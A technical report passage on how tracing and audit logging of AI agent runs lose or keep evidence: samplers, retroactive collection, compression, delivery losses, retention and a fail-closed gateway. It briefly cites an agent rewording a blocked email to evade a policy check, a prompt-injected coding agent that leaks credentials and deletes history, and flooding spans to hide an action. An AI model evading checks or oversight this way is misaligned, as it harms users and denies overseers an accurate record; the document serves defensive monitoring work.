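Fixed policies depend on someone predicting which traces will matter, so researchers have built samplers that estimate each trace's value from the data. Two recent ones are designed to help engineers find faults in applications made up of many small services, called microservices.

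Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Gleaner*, describe a sampler that starts by giving each trace an anomaly score:

A = 5 × (spans with errors) + 2 × (error messages in logs) + 1 × (warnings in logs) + a latency term

The latency term applies only if the trace takes more than 1.2 times the 90th-percentile duration for its entry point, the operation that started the request. Gleaner also turns each trace into a set of event pairs, such as "this service started, then logged this message", to measure how similar two traces are. It divides the sampling budget among the entry points and, when an alarm goes off, gives the affected entry points up to three times the average share. Within each group, it picks traces that have high scores and differ from one another.

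To test it, Yang and colleagues injected 161 faults into Train-Ticket, an open-source benchmark ticket-booking system, and recorded about 1.47 million traces. They gave samples of these traces to automated tools designed to identify the source of a fault. With 1% of the traces, ShapleyIQ ranked the true source first in 56% of cases, compared with 41% with all of them. For another tool, Nezha, the figures were 19% and 11%. Choosing a trace took 0.74 milliseconds on average, or about 12 minutes of processing a day for the example company.

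A tool can do better with 1% of the data than with all of it, because a fault leaves similar marks on many requests and the sampler removes repetitive traces that obscure the pattern. This does not help an investigator who needs one particular trace.

Gleaner would give the wrongful deletion a score of zero, because its trace has no errors, warnings or unusual delay. Gleaner also selects for variety, but this would not help much, because it strips the variable parts from log messages before comparing traces. "Deleted customer 4127" and "deleted customer 9033" become the same event. This helps with diagnosis, because thousands of identifiers would otherwise make every trace look unique. But the customer's identifier is the only difference between the wrongful deletion and a correct one, so without it the two traces have the same pattern.

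In *UniSage*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) complain that samplers usually discard data before anyone has analysed it. Their system, also called UniSage, first checks all incoming traces, logs and metrics for anomalies and ranks the services by how suspicious they look. It then values each trace by multiplying its rarity (how unusual its duration or path through the services is) by a measure of how suspicious the services on its path are. When the system finds no anomaly, it uses rarity alone.

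UniSage was tested on three datasets, Train Ticket (7,409 traces), an online shop called Hipster (297,936) and an industrial system's AIOps21 (747,125). The traces worth keeping were mainly those that passed through the faulty service shortly after a fault. When limited to 5% of all traces, UniSage kept 35.1% of these in Hipster, compared with 34.0% for the best competing sampler. It kept 22.7% in Train Ticket, compared with 15.3%, and 22.5% in AIOps21, compared with 17.2%.

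UniSage was ahead on all three, and well above the 5% that random selection would give on average, but it still lost most of the traces its designers wanted. The budget explains part of the loss, since about a quarter of the AIOps21 traces had the label, far more than a 5% sample could hold. In Hipster, however, fewer than 5% had it, and UniSage still missed about 65% of them.

### Anomalous runs and harmful runs

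Both systems look for anomalies, and Zhu and colleagues say they mean statistical deviation from fault-free behaviour, "rather than a learned or semantic notion of failure". The two studies tested faults such as network delays, exhausted processors and code exceptions. Neither tested an action that worked correctly but was harmful. Their results are therefore good evidence about diagnosis but very weak evidence about how many harmful agent runs such a sampler would keep.

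Some harmful runs do look anomalous. An agent that rewords an email to get past a policy check, as in Nian and colleagues' example, leaves a sign of the blocked attempt. In the agent applications that Zhang, Li and colleagues recorded, guardrail decisions had their own spans, so an operator could add a policy that keeps every trace with a blocked action. That seems well worth doing, because blocked actions should be fairly rare and investigators often want to see them.

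Giving priority to runs with errors makes a sampler less likely to keep other harmful runs. Suppose the example company can keep 10,000 traces a day, or 1%, and 8,000 runs a day contain an error. If the sampler keeps all 8,000 and fills the other 2,000 places at random, a run without an error has about a 0.2% chance of being kept, compared with 1% under random sampling. The sampler still keeps more harmful runs overall than random sampling would if more than 0.8% of them contain an error, which is the share among all runs. The share is probably higher among harmful runs. But the additional harmful runs it keeps all contain errors, and the run that harmed the customer in the example is less likely to be kept than under random sampling.

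An unrelated outage can make this worse. If it causes 10,000 runs to fail on the day of the deletion, those runs leave no room for any others. Gleaner limits the problem by capping the share of the budget that can go to an alarm. UniSage shows that suspecting the wrong services can also lose labelled traces. When Zhu and colleagues completely scrambled its ranking of services on the AIOps21 data, it kept 12.3% of those traces, compared with 15.5% when it used no ranking.

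A tail sampler can also use a judgment of the run's content. tianpan.co's *The OpenTelemetry Tail Sampler That Dropped Exactly the LLM Spans Your Post-Mortem* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, suggests having a small model or classifier score each conversation and write the score into a span attribute. The tail sampler then keeps traces with low scores as well as those with errors or long delays. The judge needs access to the payload and has to finish before the timer runs out. It also needs a low false-positive rate, because wrongly flagging 1% of the company's harmless runs would by itself use up the budget of 10,000 traces a day.

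A judge might catch the wrongful deletion, depending on how it happened. If the search for duplicates returned two people with different addresses and the sub-agent deleted one anyway, the mistake is visible in the payload. If the search tool wrongly listed the customer as a duplicate, the sub-agent followed its instructions using the information it had, and even a careful judge would find nothing wrong. Nothing in the trace shows that the customer was not a duplicate, and the company learns this from the customer 45 days later.

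## Recording everything locally and collecting it when a problem is detected

With retroactive sampling, each machine keeps its own spans in local memory for a short time and sends them to a central collector only if software detects a problem. Tail sampling instead sends every span to the collector, which then discards most of them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues proposed retroactive sampling and their system Hindsight in 2022, and presented the final version in 2023 at NSDI, a networked systems conference. They compare Hindsight to a car's dash-cam, which films continuously and saves the recent footage when it detects a jolt.

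This method works because writing to local memory uses far fewer resources than sending and processing data. Hindsight took about 8 nanoseconds to record a 32-byte event. An operator can therefore record every run in full, but something has to detect a problem and trigger collection before new data overwrites the old.

### Triggers and breadcrumbs

Hindsight reserves a pool of memory on each machine (1 GB by default). The traced application writes its spans there, and a separate helper process keeps an index of where each trace's data is. When the pool is 80% full, the helper starts deleting whole traces, beginning with the one that has gone longest without new data.

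A trigger is code in the application that checks for a symptom and, if it finds one, gives the trace identifier to the helper process. Hindsight comes with triggers for exceptions, rare types of request and unusually high values, such as long delays. Developers can also write their own.

The machine that detects the symptom often has only part of the trace. To find the rest, Hindsight uses breadcrumbs, which are the addresses of other machines that handled the same request. Each request carries the address of the machine it came from, and the receiving machine stores it. After a trigger fires, a central coordinator follows the first machine's breadcrumbs to other machines, collects the breadcrumbs stored there, and continues until it has reached every machine involved. Each machine protects its part of the trace from deletion and sends it to storage. In the tests, the search for machines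 took less than 13 milliseconds under normal conditions and up to 86 milliseconds under overload.

Suppose the parent agent and the sub-agent in the example run on different machines, and every call to the deletion tool fires a trigger. The trigger fires at 14.4 seconds. A breadcrumb leads from the sub-agent's machine to the parent's, and both machines send the spans they have so far. The trace stays marked, so they also send the later spans, and the company gets all eleven spans.

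The trigger would still work if the deletion had to wait a minute for approval, by which time a tail sampler's 30-second timer would have run out. But the earlier spans must still be in memory. Those on the parent's machine are the most likely to be lost, because it receives no new data for this trace while the parent waits for the sub-agent, and Hindsight discards idle traces first.

One trigger can also collect several traces. In a test on the Hadoop file system, Zhang, Xie and colleagues had a trigger collect the traces of the ten preceding requests whenever a request had waited unusually long in a queue. This recovered the traces of all ten slow requests they had injected to block the queue. An agent framework could use the same feature to collect the traces of earlier prompts in a session. Claude Code, for example, records a separate trace for each prompt.

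### How much Hindsight collected

The main test used the simulated system of 93 services on which tail sampling had reduced peak throughput by 14%. Zhang, Xie and colleagues randomly marked 1% of requests as edge cases, meaning rare requests an engineer would want to examine. They compared Hindsight with head and tail sampling in OpenTelemetry and Jaeger at up to 14,000 requests a second.

| Method | Edge cases with a complete trace | Highest network traffic |
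|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s |

Peak throughput with Hindsight was within 3.5% of that without tracing. In the smaller two-service test, Hindsight recorded 330 MB of trace data a second and reduced peak throughput by 0.9%. It used 0.3 processor cores, compared with 4.5 for tail sampling.

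These results are strong for collection but provide little evidence about detection, because the test software itself decided which requests were edge cases and fired a trigger as soon as each one finished. If an operator's triggers detect only 30% of harmful agent runs, Hindsight can collect at most 30% of them.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tested a faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests, alongside two that fired on 0.1% and 1%, while limiting how much data each machine could send. Hindsight still collected nearly all the traces for the two rarer triggers, because it divides capacity among triggers. A noisy alert would therefore be less likely to crowd out a rare one in Hindsight than in a tail sampler with a single capacity limit.

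### How long the data lasts

The event horizon is the time between recording data and overwriting it. It is approximately

event horizon = buffer size / write rate

A 1 GB buffer that receives 10 MB a second lasts 100 seconds. Zhang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their default buffer lasts about a minute in practice, and they expect tens of seconds to be enough because automatic triggers usually fire quickly. They also tested a 100 MB buffer with delayed triggers. With a delay of 3 seconds, more than 90% of the requested traces were still complete, but at 6.4 seconds fewer than 20% were. A trace is incomplete as soon as one machine deletes its part, so the machine with the shortest event horizon sets the limit.

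The example company writes much less data, about 5.8 MB a second in total. If it spreads its agents evenly over 20 machines, a 1 GB buffer on each lasts a little under an hour. The customer complains after 45 days, by which time the company has written 22.5 TB (500 GB a day for 45 days). Keeping all of it in memory would take more than 1.1 TB on each machine, so the company would have to store 45 days of data on disk.

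Some recent tools already buffer traces on disk, though for much shorter periods. VictoriaMetrics (2026), a maker of monitoring databases, built a prototype of retroactive sampling for OpenTelemetry that holds spans in a queue on each machine's disk. For each span, the machine sends the collector only 33 bytes, containing the trace identifier, start and end times and a status code. It then waits (a minute, for example) to learn which traces to forward. At 15,000 to 30,000 spans a second, the prototype used 70% less network traffic than tail sampling and 60–70% less processing and memory. Elastic reports that moving the buffer of OpenTelemetry's tail sampler to disk increased processing but cut memory use by up to 65%, which lets operators set longer waits.

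The collector would have no reason to keep the trace of the wrongful deletion based on the 33 bytes, because the deletion succeeded in a normal amount of time. VictoriaMetrics suggests that each machine apply any rule that needs only one span and report to the collector which traces it selected. A rule that selects traces with a `delete_records` call could be applied this way.

With a 1 TB disk on each of its 20 machines, the example company could hold about 40 days of spans. It would then be storing nearly everything and would save mainly on network traffic. An investigator would also have to search 20 machines that might have been replaced by then.

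### Which harms raise an alarm in time

Whether retroactive sampling preserves the evidence depends on how soon software can detect the problem. The table is based on two assumptions: the event horizon is one hour, and blocked calls, errors and rejected requests trigger collection.

| Event | First detectable sign | Is the trace still in memory? |
|---|---|---|
| A guardrail blocks a tool call | At the call | Yes |
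| An agent rewords a blocked email and sends it | At the blocked attempt | Yes, and Hindsight also collects the later steps |
| A tool fails after deleting half the records | At the error | Yes |
| A reviewer rejects an action after the agent has waited two hours | At the rejection | Probably not |
| An email contains confidential information that no filter recognises | The recipient's report a day later | No |
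| An agent deletes the wrong customer's records | The customer's complaint after 45 days | No |

Policy alerts are particularly suitable triggers, because the software that raises the alert already has the run's identifier.

For the last two events in the table, the operator can trigger collection on the action itself instead of having to detect the harm. For deletions, this would collect the same runs as the tail sampling policy that names the tool, and the company would again have to list the relevant tools in advance.

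Even then, the result would not be an audit record, because Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe triggers as "best effort" and Hindsight discards trigger requests that exceed a rate limit.

### When a container and its buffer disappear together

Hindsight's memory pool survives an application crash because the helper process keeps running and can still send the data, but the data is lost if the machine fails. Containers, which are isolated environments that share a machine, can cause a similar problem even when nothing fails.

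Suppose the company runs each agent instance in its own container, with the trace buffer inside, and removes the container when the instance finishes. The sub-agent finishes at 19.9 seconds. If the first trigger fires at 23.3 seconds, when the parent calls the email tool, the breadcrumb leads to a container that no longer exists. The parent's spans show a 16.4-second delegation with no spans beneath it, and the record of the deletion is lost.

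The sub-agent's part of the trace could therefore be collected for less than four seconds after the sub-agent finished, however large its buffer was. Short-lived sub-agents are the most at risk of losing trace data this way, because their parents often discover a problem only after reading their results.

The company could keep the buffer on the host machine, outside the containers. In Hindsight's current design, each traced process has its own helper process, but Zhang, Xie and colleagues see no reason why applications could not share one buffer per machine. A buffer on the host would preserve the data until the company shut the host down, which may happen every evening if it rents machines according to demand. To keep the remaining spans, or at least those from runs with consequential actions, the company would have to send them elsewhere before each shutdown.

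### How Mint keeps a compressed form of every trace

In ordinary engineering, too, people often ask for a trace only after a longer delay. On 25 March 2024, analysts at Alibaba wanted to examine particular requests from four days earlier, but the sampler had already discarded their traces. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 27.17% of Alibaba's trace queries over 30 days failed because the sampler had not kept the trace. Alibaba was using both head and tail sampling at the time. The system the paper presents, also called Mint, keeps at least an approximate version of every trace.

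Mint separates what many spans have in common from what varies between them. It compares the values of each text attribute word by word and groups those that are at least 80% alike. It stores one pattern per group, with the variable parts masked, so two long database commands that differ only in a customer number share a pattern. It replaces numbers with ranges, each three times as wide as the one before. A duration of 24 seconds would become "between 9 and 27 seconds".

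Mint then does the same for the arrangement of spans. On each machine, it records which span patterns occur beneath which others and stores each arrangement once. In one Alibaba service, 146,985 traces reduced to 11 span patterns and 8 arrangements. Mint records which traces had which arrangement in Bloom filters, compact data structures that test whether an identifier belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an identifier that was added to it, but at Mint's default setting it wrongly matches about 1% of other identifiers.

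Mint sends the patterns and filters to central storage for every trace. The exact values stay in a 4 MB buffer on each machine, and Mint sends them only for traces that it selects as unusual or that match the operator's sampling rules. For all other traces, the exact values are lost once newer ones fill the buffer.

On two open-source benchmark systems, an online shop and Train-Ticket, Mint reduced storage to an average of 2.7% of the full volume and network traffic to 4.2%. It kept exact values for the 5% of requests that the researchers had labelled abnormal and an approximate version of the rest. A 5% head sample takes up about 5% of the full volume and keeps no data from the other 95% of requests. During a 14-day trial at Alibaba, Mint returned at least an approximate trace for every query.

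### What an approximate trace reveals about the deletion

If Mint did not select the trace of the wrongful deletion, the investigator would get the sequence of steps with the details masked. It would show that the parent delegated a task and that the sub-agent called the deletion tool, but not whose records the tool deleted. About 10,000 runs that day could match that description.

The investigator would also need the trace identifier to find the run, because a Bloom filter can check for a given identifier but can't list those it contains. The company would have to get the identifiers from another source, such as an application log.

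An approximate record can still rule out suspects, which a small random sample rarely can. Suppose again that 100 instances could have made the deletion and the company knows their trace identifiers. If 1% of the other 99 also deleted something, and one filter with a 1% false-match rate covers the relevant period, about three instances would match on average, including the one responsible. If Mint received all the spans from the other 97, they could be ruled out, because the filter never misses a real match. But if the 100 suspects were all account-cleaning agents, most would have deleted something, so few could be ruled out.

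To keep the customer's identifier, the company could configure Mint to select every trace with a deletion. The company would also need a much larger buffer, because at 500 KB a run, 4 MB holds the content of eight runs, or about 14 seconds of activity on each of the 20 machines.

A system can also drop individual spans instead of details. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes Autoscope, which keeps the critical spans of each trace and analyses the application's source code to preserve the trace's structure. This suits ordinary services, where the code largely determines the order of operations. In an agent run, the model chooses the next tool, so the code alone can't show whether a missing span was a search or a deletion.

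### Whether agent text compresses as well

Mint's patterns work because the same line of code produces text with the same template each time. Prompts, model responses and documents have no such template, so Mint would probably treat most of their text as variable and discard it for unselected traces. This would save a lot of space but lose the evidence of why an agent acted.

Keeping all the text requires lossless compression, which lets software rebuild the original exactly. Huang and colleagues tested this separately on six sets of Alibaba traces, which Mint compressed by factors of 23 to 45. Those traces came from ordinary services and contain far more repetition than free text is likely to have.

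Chen, Pu and Zheng (2025), in *Tracezip*, describe a system that avoids sending attribute values that earlier spans have already delivered. It saves about 10–45% on top of general compression tools such as gzip. In most of the software they studied, a large share of the values recurred many times. The exception was Kafka, a message queue, which is a case closer to agent text because its spans included the messages themselves, so most values were unique.

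*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that gzip typically compresses new text without much repetition to about a third of its original size. A language model can compress text further by predicting each token and storing only the information needed to correct the prediction, which leaves about a tenth of the original size for text similar to the model's training data. But the example company would have to run a model over roughly 125 billion tokens a day and keep that exact model for as long as it might need to read the records.

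Agent records do contain one kind of repetition that ordinary text lacks. Each model call includes the history so far, and some software saves the whole history again at every step. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what eight agent frameworks left on disk after answering questions about a set of documents. One saved nothing, while LangGraph stored each byte of content 12.8 times on average. In a separate test, a LangGraph agent that checked a 2 KB status file 200 times left 323 MB of data.

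Yu and colleagues then stored each repeated block once and compressed it. This made the records of the seven frameworks that saved data 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and the restored files passed every check. The smallest reduction was for OpenAI's agent toolkit, which adds each message to its log only once. The documents were synthetic and probably easier to compress than real ones, so even 4.8 may be too high for a log without repeated histories.

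Applied to the example company's 22.5 TB, these measurements give a wide range:

| Method | What the researchers measured | Reduction factor | Size of 45 days of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Most ordinary text | About 3 | 7.4 TB |
| Prediction by a language model | Text similar to the model's training data | About 10 | 2.3 TB |
| Storing repeated blocks once | Records of seven agent frameworks | 4.8–32.7 | 0.7–4.7 TB |
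| Mint's lossless compression | Traces of Alibaba services | 23–45 | 0.5–1.0 TB |

The third row is the best guide if the company's spans repeat the conversation history, and the first row is if they don't. Either way, after 45 days the company would still have the customer's identifier and the text of every step.

Run size is a bigger uncertainty than compression. Yu and colleagues also examined a supply-chain quoting system in commercial use, where the median task left 715 KB on disk, close to the 500 KB assumed here. But one task in ten left 81 MB or more, and the operator's totals imply an average of about 56 MB. Those figures include snapshots and debugging files as well as the agents' conversations. If the example company's runs had the same average, 45 days of uncompressed data would take up about 2,500 TB.

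## How records are lost to expiry, overload, crashes and truncation

An operator that doesn't sample its traces and has plenty of storage can still lose the record of the wrongful deletion. The span has to reach the trace store from the agent's process with the details an investigator needs, and stay there until someone looks for it. Standard tracing software discards data at several points along the way, mostly to avoid slowing or crashing the application.

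### Inside the agent's process

In the example run, the deletion span, b5, ends at 15.2 seconds. The tracing library exports only finished spans. Under OpenTelemetry's specification, a finished span normally joins a queue in the process's memory, and the library sends the queue's contents every five seconds, or sooner if 512 spans are waiting. If the sub-agent's process crashes at 17 seconds with b5 still in the queue, the span is lost, even though the customer's records have already been deleted.

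A process that shuts down normally first sends what is left in its queue, but a process that the operator kills cannot. If the company removes the sub-agent's container as soon as the sub-agent finishes, at 19.9 seconds, the process has probably already sent b5, but b1, the span for the sub-agent's whole run, has only just ended and is still in the queue. The record of the deletion then reaches storage without the span that connects it to the parent agent's request, and the investigator has to infer the connection from the shared trace identifier.

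The library can also send everything immediately on request. OpenTelemetry advises using this only where absolutely necessary, for example on platforms that may suspend a process after each call. Short-lived sub-agents look like a similar case.

Some spans never enter the queue because they never end. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* makes the programmer responsible for ending every span. Contributors to OpenTelemetry's JavaScript library proposed a warning about this in its documentation, because programmers who expect the library to end a span can lose it without seeing an error. Even a correct program can leave a span open. If the tool hangs waiting for a reply after the database has deleted the records, and someone kills the process, no span records the deletion. In an eight-hour run, the root span stays open until the run ends, so a crash near the end leaves hundreds of tool spans without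 their root span.

An operator can guard against this with a custom span processor, a component that the library calls when a span starts and when it ends. The processor could write a line to disk before the tool runs. That line wouldn't include the result of the call, but an investigator would know from it that the call had begun.

The queue holds 2,048 spans by default, and the library drops any that arrive when it is full. The example company produces about 35 spans a second on each of its 20 machines. If each machine has one queue and nothing can leave it, the queue fills in about a minute. A setting in *batch_span_processor.go*, from OpenTelemetry's Go source code, makes the application wait for space instead. Short waits would matter little because agents already spend most of their time waiting for a model, but a long outage would stop them.

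### Between the agent and the trace store

The spans usually pass through a collector on their way to the trace store. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, which defines how programs exchange telemetry, lets a sender using HTTP retry after only four errors, all of which indicate overload or a temporary problem reaching the server. The sender has to drop the batch after a general "internal server error", so a brief bug in the collector can destroy spans that would have gone through a minute later. If the server accepts only part of a batch, it reports how many spans it rejected, and the sender must not retry.

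Records can also be lost because a message is too large, and agents' spans are unusually large. Servers that use gRPC, a common protocol for these transfers, typically reject messages above 4 MiB (about 4.2 MB), and the sender has to drop the rejected batch. At the example company, a span with its content averages about 8.3 KB, so a full batch of 512 spans is roughly 4.3 MB. Each machine normally sends only about 175 spans every five seconds, or 1.4 MB, which is well under the limit. But when a machine produces three times its usual volume, the batches fill up and the server starts rejecting them. OpenTelemetry recommends a limit of 64 MiB, which would solve the problem for runs of this size.

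The trace store may also be down. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, the collector then queues unsent batches in memory, often with room for 1,000, and retries for up to five minutes by default. With 20 machines each sending a batch every five seconds, the example company would fill that queue in a little over four minutes. In a one-hour outage, it would lose about 56 minutes of spans, including the records of roughly 78,000 consequential actions.

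A longer queue in memory puts more data at risk, because a collector that crashes loses all of it. Grafana Labs' *Retry on RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED failure* warns that badly configured collectors can hold so much data for retries that they run out of memory and crash. Keeping the queue on disk is safer, because a restarted collector can resume where it stopped. Putting a message queue such as Kafka between collectors is also safer. An hour of the company's data is only about 21 GB. The company would also have to raise the retry limit, or the collector would still give up after five minutes. Elastic leaves the sending queue in its own collector off by default. It says that persistent export failures most often come from a storage cluster that is too small for the incoming data.

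The agent's process can't detect most of these losses. It receives a success response when the collector accepts a batch, even if the collector later discards it, and OpenTelemetry treats end-to-end delivery as outside the protocol's scope. Collectors count the spans they fail to send but, as with the tail sampler's counters, the totals don't identify the affected runs.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

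Such losses can continue for weeks in a system that appears healthy. In October 2024, Business Insider reported that Microsoft had told customers that a bug had disrupted its collection of log data between 2 and 19 September. The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which monitors security.

Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes the company's preliminary review. Microsoft had introduced a bug in its log-collection software while fixing a different problem. When the upload address changed rapidly while the software was sending data, the part that sent the data gradually locked up. The rest kept collecting logs and writing them to a local cache, so a restart would normally release the backlog. But if the cache filled up before a restart, the software overwrote the oldest entries, and Microsoft could not recover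 them.

Microsoft detected the bug on 5 September, three days after it began, according to the security company Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024). A workaround, restarting the software or the servers, was in place by 19 September, but some services had gaps in their logs until 3 October. Customers' services kept running throughout. One of the few side effects was that Microsoft under-billed for a code-signing service because its signing logs were incomplete.

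Microsoft said it had contacted all affected customers, but the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and not heard from the company. An investigator at either one could easily have taken a missing sign-in record as proof that nobody had signed in.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for at least four weeks in 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log some changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication. Microsoft repaired the logging by 5 October, but it soon became unreliable again for two of the four kinds of event and was still unreliable in March 2026.

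### Missing and shortened fields

A span can also arrive without its payload. Like Anthropic's Agent SDK, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leave the payload out by default, because it is often large and may be sensitive. According to the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, the conventions have since moved to a separate repository, where recording content is still opt-in.

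For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. It also recommends that libraries supporting such uploads run them whether or not the sampler keeps the span. A company that samples 1% of its traces could therefore still have the text of every run. It would need to save the trace identifier with each text, because most of the spans containing the references would be gone.

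An investigator needs this content mainly to explain an action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to the system's design, the context it was working in, and the agent's own errors in understanding or deciding. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the payload and, ideally, the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model wrote out before acting.

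Size limits mostly affect these longer texts. OpenTelemetry's *Common specification concepts* sets no default limit on the length of an attribute's value, but a trace store may have its own. The monitoring company New Relic lists a maximum of 4,095 characters and truncates longer text. Google Cloud truncates or discards log data to keep each entry within 256 KiB. If an agent deleted 1,000 customers' records in one call, and the trace stored their ten-character identifiers in a JSON list, New Relic's limit would leave room for about 315. The other 685 or so customers could not tell from the trace whether the call had deleted their data.

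Truncating a conversation can do even more damage, because messages normally run from oldest to newest and cutting off the end removes those just before the action. OpenTelemetry allows libraries to shorten each message separately instead, which at least preserves the sequence.

Each span also has a default limit of 128 attributes. The library discards any attribute added after that, and the specification doesn't require it to log a warning. If an operator adds the user's identity to an already crowded span, the library could discard it.

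### Retention and discovery delay

Once a complete record is in storage, the main threat is scheduled deletion. Mitiga says organisations typically keep data in their security-monitoring systems for no more than 30 to 90 days because of cost and performance. Mitiga sells longer storage, so it has an interest in making this look inadequate, but the range is a reasonable starting point. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. When the customer complains after 45 days, a company with 30-day retention has already deleted the trace that 90-day retention would have kept.

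Other harms will come to light sooner or later than this. A simple model of the discovery delay is the exponential distribution, in which a harm that is still unnoticed has the same chance of discovery on each following day. If the mean delay is m days and the retention period is R days, the share of harms discovered before deletion is

1 − e^(−R/m)

With a mean of 60 days, half of all harms come to light within about 42 days, so the 45-day complaint is an ordinary case. The 60-day figure is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with it:

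| Retention period | Discovered in time, mean delay 15 days | Mean delay 60 days | Mean delay 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 61% | 21% | 7% |
| 30 days | 86% | 39% | 15% |
| 90 days | Over 99% | 78% | 39% |
| 180 days | Over 99% | 95% | 63% |

A mean of 15 days might suit payments that customers check regularly, but an owner who rarely opens an account could take much longer to notice that it was wrongly deleted.

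The company also needs time to react. If it takes three days to find the relevant traces and stop their deletion, a 30-day retention period leaves 27 days to discover a harm. With a mean discovery time of 60 days, the share of harms discovered in time falls from 39% to 36%.

A company that stores content separately from spans has two retention periods. If it keeps spans for 180 days but deletes prompts and tool results after 30, an investigator on day 45 can still find out which instance made the call, but cannot read the prompts and tool results that the span refers to.

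### The survival formula

The chance that a usable record exists when someone needs it is

S = p × d × f × P(D < R)

Here p is the sampling rate, d is the chance that the needed spans reach storage, and f is the chance that the needed fields survive in them. The last term is the probability that the discovery delay D is shorter than the retention period R.

With 1% sampling, 30-day retention, a mean delay of 60 days and no other losses, the result is 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 0.39 = 0.0039. About one in 250 harmful runs leaves a trace that is available when someone needs it. The last column of the table adds moderate losses, chosen for illustration.

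| Sampling rate | Retention period | Usable record, no other losses | Usable record if d = 98% and f = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 0.39% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 180 days | 0.95% | 0.88% |
| 100% | 30 days | 39% | 37% |
| 100% | 180 days | 95% | 88% |

Delivery losses hardly matter at a 1% sampling rate, because most traces were never recorded, but they become important once the company keeps every trace. With the losses in the last column, the result could not exceed 93% even with unlimited retention.

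The product is also zero if any one term is zero. If the company doesn't record tool arguments anywhere, f is zero for the question of whose records the sub-agent deleted, but it could still be close to 100% for the question of which instance made the call.

The delivery term has to cover every span the question requires. To trace the deletion back to the employee's request, an investigator would ideally have b5, b1, a3 and a1. If each span arrived independently 98% of the time, all four would arrive 92% of the time, and all 60 spans of a typical run would arrive only 30% of the time. In practice, spans tend to be lost in batches, so fewer runs lose spans than if losses were independent, but the affected runs lose more.

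### When losses coincide

Multiplying the four terms assumes that a trace's chance of surviving one stage does not depend on what happened at another, and that average rates apply to harmful runs.

Overload can make the second assumption false, because the event that causes the harm may also cause the overload. For example, an agent stuck in a loop could delete thousands of records and produce enough spans to fill the queue. Suppose the delivery rate is 99.9% in normal conditions and 60% during overloads, which affect 1% of all runs. The average delivery rate is then 99.5%, but if half of the harmful runs happen during overloads, the rate for harmful runs is about 80%. Someone who wanted to hide an action could also cause an overload deliberately by first sending a few thousand meaningless spans.

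Averages over long periods are misleading for the same reason. If a company lost half its records for 17 days, roughly the length of Microsoft's main gap, its delivery rate for the year would still be about 98%. But a harm during those 17 days would have only a 50% chance of being recorded.

Sampling by outcome creates a different dependence, because runs with errors are more likely to be sampled and tend to attract attention sooner. For example, half of all harmful runs might contain an error. The company keeps every trace from these runs and discovers the harm after two days on average. The other half look normal, so the sampler keeps 1% of their traces, and the company discovers the harm after 118 days on average. The mean discovery time across all harmful runs is still 60 days.

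With 30-day retention, about 50% of the harmful runs in this example leave a usable trace. The sampler keeps 50.5% of harmful runs and the company discovers 61% of the harms in time, so multiplying these averages gives 31%, which underestimates the overall share. The company would do better to apply the formula to each kind of run separately. For runs that look normal, such as the wrongful deletion, the chance of a usable trace is about 0.2%.

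## How a complete audit record is produced and checked

Sampling, crashes and full queues can all leave the wrongful deletion unrecorded, because the agent acts whether or not a record has been stored. For the audit record to be complete, software must safely store an entry for each action before allowing the action to go ahead.

No log contains everything that happens in a system, so a record can be complete only for a stated set of events, meaning that every event in the set has an entry. The example company could choose its deletions, payments and other consequential actions, which total two million a day. That would be enough to find the instance that deleted the customer's records. It could instead choose all tool calls, which would total about 22 million a day if they make up the same share of spans as in the example trace. To find out why the sub-agent picked that customer, the company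 would also need the model calls and their content, bringing the total close to 60 million spans and 500 GB a day.

A narrow set of recorded events can leave out the cause of an action. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a bug report with hidden instructions, sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outsider and deletes the project's history. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate. It may be complete for tool calls, but the set does not include the bug report's text.

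The company should define the set by effects, such as the removal of a customer's records from the database. If it defined the set as all calls that reach its recording software, coverage would always be 100%, and a deletion that took another route wouldn't count as missing. A definition by effects also includes new tools, such as the `merge_accounts` tool that a tail sampling policy would miss.

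Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, find that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a general baseline for audit trails, which should be automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions. Regulators have not settled on one list of events to record.

### Storing an entry before the action

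Suppose the example company sends all consequential actions through a gateway, a separate program that alone holds the passwords for the database, the payment system and the mail server. When the sub-agent decides to delete a customer's records, the steps are as follows:

1. The sub-agent's software sends the gateway the tool's name, the arguments and a credential that identifies the instance.
2. The gateway checks the credential and gives the action a unique identifier.
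3. The gateway writes an intent entry and waits until storage confirms that the entry would survive a crash.
4. The gateway calls the deletion tool.
5. The gateway writes an outcome entry with the tool's result or error.
6. The gateway returns the result to the sub-agent.

If the third step fails, the gateway refuses the action. Engineers call this failing closed.

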